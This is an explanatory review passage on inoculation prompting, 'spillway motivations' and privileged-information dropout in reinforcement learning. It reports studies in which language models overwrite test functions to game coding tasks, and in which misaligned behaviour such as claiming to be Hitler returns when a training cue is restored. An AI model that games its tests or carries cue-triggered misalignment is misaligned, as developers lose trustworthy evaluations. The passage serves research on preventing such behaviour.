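Inoculation is less reliable when the model discovers the exploit during reinforcement learning. One benchmark gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model coding problems in which it could overwrite the function that tested its answers. Without countermeasures, the trained model gamed about 79% of new problems. With inoculation, it gamed few problems in some runs and almost all of them in others. The most protective prompt described the loophole, but it also harmed the model's coding the most. Penalizing every exploit kept gaming near zero, but this required a monitor that always recognized the exploit.

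*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* tests a related method that changes the information instead of removing it. Developers first train the model to have a mild, easily satisfied preference for a high score, alongside its wish to do what users intend. During reinforcement learning, the prompt leaves this preference unsatisfied. At deployment, the prompt states that the model's score is 1 whatever it does, so the model should have no reason to game the task.

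The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems whose visible tests contained an error, so correct programs earned nothing.

| Method | Gaming at test time |
|---|---|
| Inoculation with a general request to game the tests | About 50% |
| Inoculation with a description of the exploit | About 0% |
| Spillway, with example responses before reinforcement learning | About 10% |
| Spillway, without those examples | About 100% |

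The comparison favours the spillway method, whose model received extra training before reinforcement learning, including 200 problems on which it practised gaming. The inoculated models received no such training. The evaluation also used only ten held-out problems. Describing the exploit worked best, but a developer who already knows the exploit could often detect and penalise it instead. Since every problem was flawed, the training taught no useful skill, and the researchers acknowledge that leaving the model untrained would have been the best option.

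### When the cue comes back

A behaviour that disappears when a prompt is removed may return when the prompt is restored. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those examples, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the resulting model almost never made the claim when tested without a system prompt.

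Restoring the prompt in those nine models raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the claim back at substantial rates, so the models were responding partly to the prompt's form rather than its meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, the claim returned only when the new prompt's wording was very similar to the original.

Restoring a training prompt causes less misalignment when the model was trained on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions falsely, using a prompt that asked for false answers. Restoring the exact prompt produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite prompts had no observed effect. Training on a model's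 own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, but it is still supervised training, and the experiment measured broad misalignment rather than test gaming.

In later work, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that telling a model it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode also increased misalignment. Coding agents often work in sandboxes, so a real deployment could contain such a cue by accident. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced. This might help developers choose which prompts to test. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes a repair that shows the model the inoculation prompt again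 but trains it on the answers it gives without the prompt.

### Preparing a policy for removal

If the lamp is dark in some training episodes, the agent can learn to read the sign in those episodes and follow the lamp in the rest, which prepares it for a missing lamp but not for one that gives the wrong signal.

Now suppose the lamp always lights up, but in a fraction $q$ of episodes it picks a door at random. Obeying it earns

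$$\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right) - \frac{q}{2} = 1-q$$

Reading the sign earns 0.9, so when $q$ is above 0.1, the agent earns more by ignoring the lamp and always reading the sign. This earns 0.1 less than following the lamp when the lamp is right, but the agent still earns 0.9 when the lamp is missing or wrong.

Designers can also withdraw an input gradually. The "Guided Observability" method in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the policy privileged observations at first and drops them with increasing probability, until none remain halfway through training.

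Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, use privileged information in a less direct way. It controls how much noise the training program adds to the policy's ordinary features:

$$z = h(x) \odot \text{LogNormal}\left(0,\, h^*(x^*)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the ordinary observation, $x^*$ is the privileged information, and $h$ and $h^*$ are learned networks. The noise can hide features that don't matter, so the policy learns to rely on those that do. At deployment the noise is zero and $x^*$ is not needed. In a task with three linked rooms, this method came closest to matching an agent that always saw the full map. It also did better than copying a privileged teacher. An agent whose noise followed a fixed schedule did poorly. The study covers one small environment with five runs per method.

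The clearest comparison for language models comes from removing the grader's criteria. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with rubrics and tested it on medical questions.

| Rubric in the prompt during training | HealthBench-500 | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.4 | 61.8 |
| Never shown | 52.0 | 62.3 |
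| Always shown | 36.8 | 57.9 |
| Shown, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 63.5 |

In the last row, the model wrote a group of $G$ answers to each question, and answer $i$ came with a fraction of the rubric's criteria equal to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}} \times \frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

where $t$ is the share of training completed. At the start, one answer in each group had the whole rubric and another had none of it. With the best settings, $\alpha = 125$ and $t_0 = 0.2$, the first factor falls from 99% to 1% between about 16% and 24% of the way through training. The model therefore spent more than three quarters of its training without the rubric. Slower schedules did worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to dependence on the rubric.

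The method also trained the model to produce answers from the question alone, even when those answers were written with the rubric in view. This resembles learning from an informed teacher and may explain some of the advantage over showing the rubric throughout. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so part of the gain could come from better satisfying that kind of grader. The gain on MedQA, a multiple-choice test, was much smaller.

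After information is removed, agents can also keep using an approach that depended on it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote robot programs using exact simulator states, then adapted them to camera images. The earlier program was sometimes a useful starting point, but agents tended to patch it instead of reorganising it. This held them back when the program relied on precision that the camera could not provide.

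### Intact, missing and false

A minimal test runs the same frozen policy from the same starting situations under three conditions, with the information intact, missing or false. The policy is frozen because further training could change its behaviour, as it did when the caregiver left. The table gives four agents' average rewards in the lamp version of the two-door task. In the first three columns of results, the doormat lies in front of the correct door, as it did in training.

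| Agent | Lamp intact | Lamp missing | Lamp false | Lamp missing, mat placed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the lamp, otherwise guesses | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Obeys the lamp, otherwise reads the sign | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Always reads the sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always goes to the mat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second and third agents score the same when the lamp is missing but differently in the false condition. The agent that follows the mat gets the best results in all three conditions, so the test also has to vary other cues that agents might use in place of the information. In the last column, the agent that follows the mat and the one that guesses both average 0, so they differ only in their actions.

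In the "missing" condition, replacing an input with zero supplies false information if zero is a valid reading. For Lee's drone, a last command of zero would mean "hover". A separate signal that marks the input as unavailable avoids this problem, but the policy must have seen that signal in training, or its novelty alone could disrupt the policy. In the "false" condition, the values should be plausible, so Lee took them from other moments of the simulated flights. Hubinger's altered reward display is another example of this condition.

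For a model trained with an inoculation prompt, the three conditions are the original prompt, no prompt, and a prompt that says the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three and would have missed most of the behaviour they found if they had tested only with no prompt.
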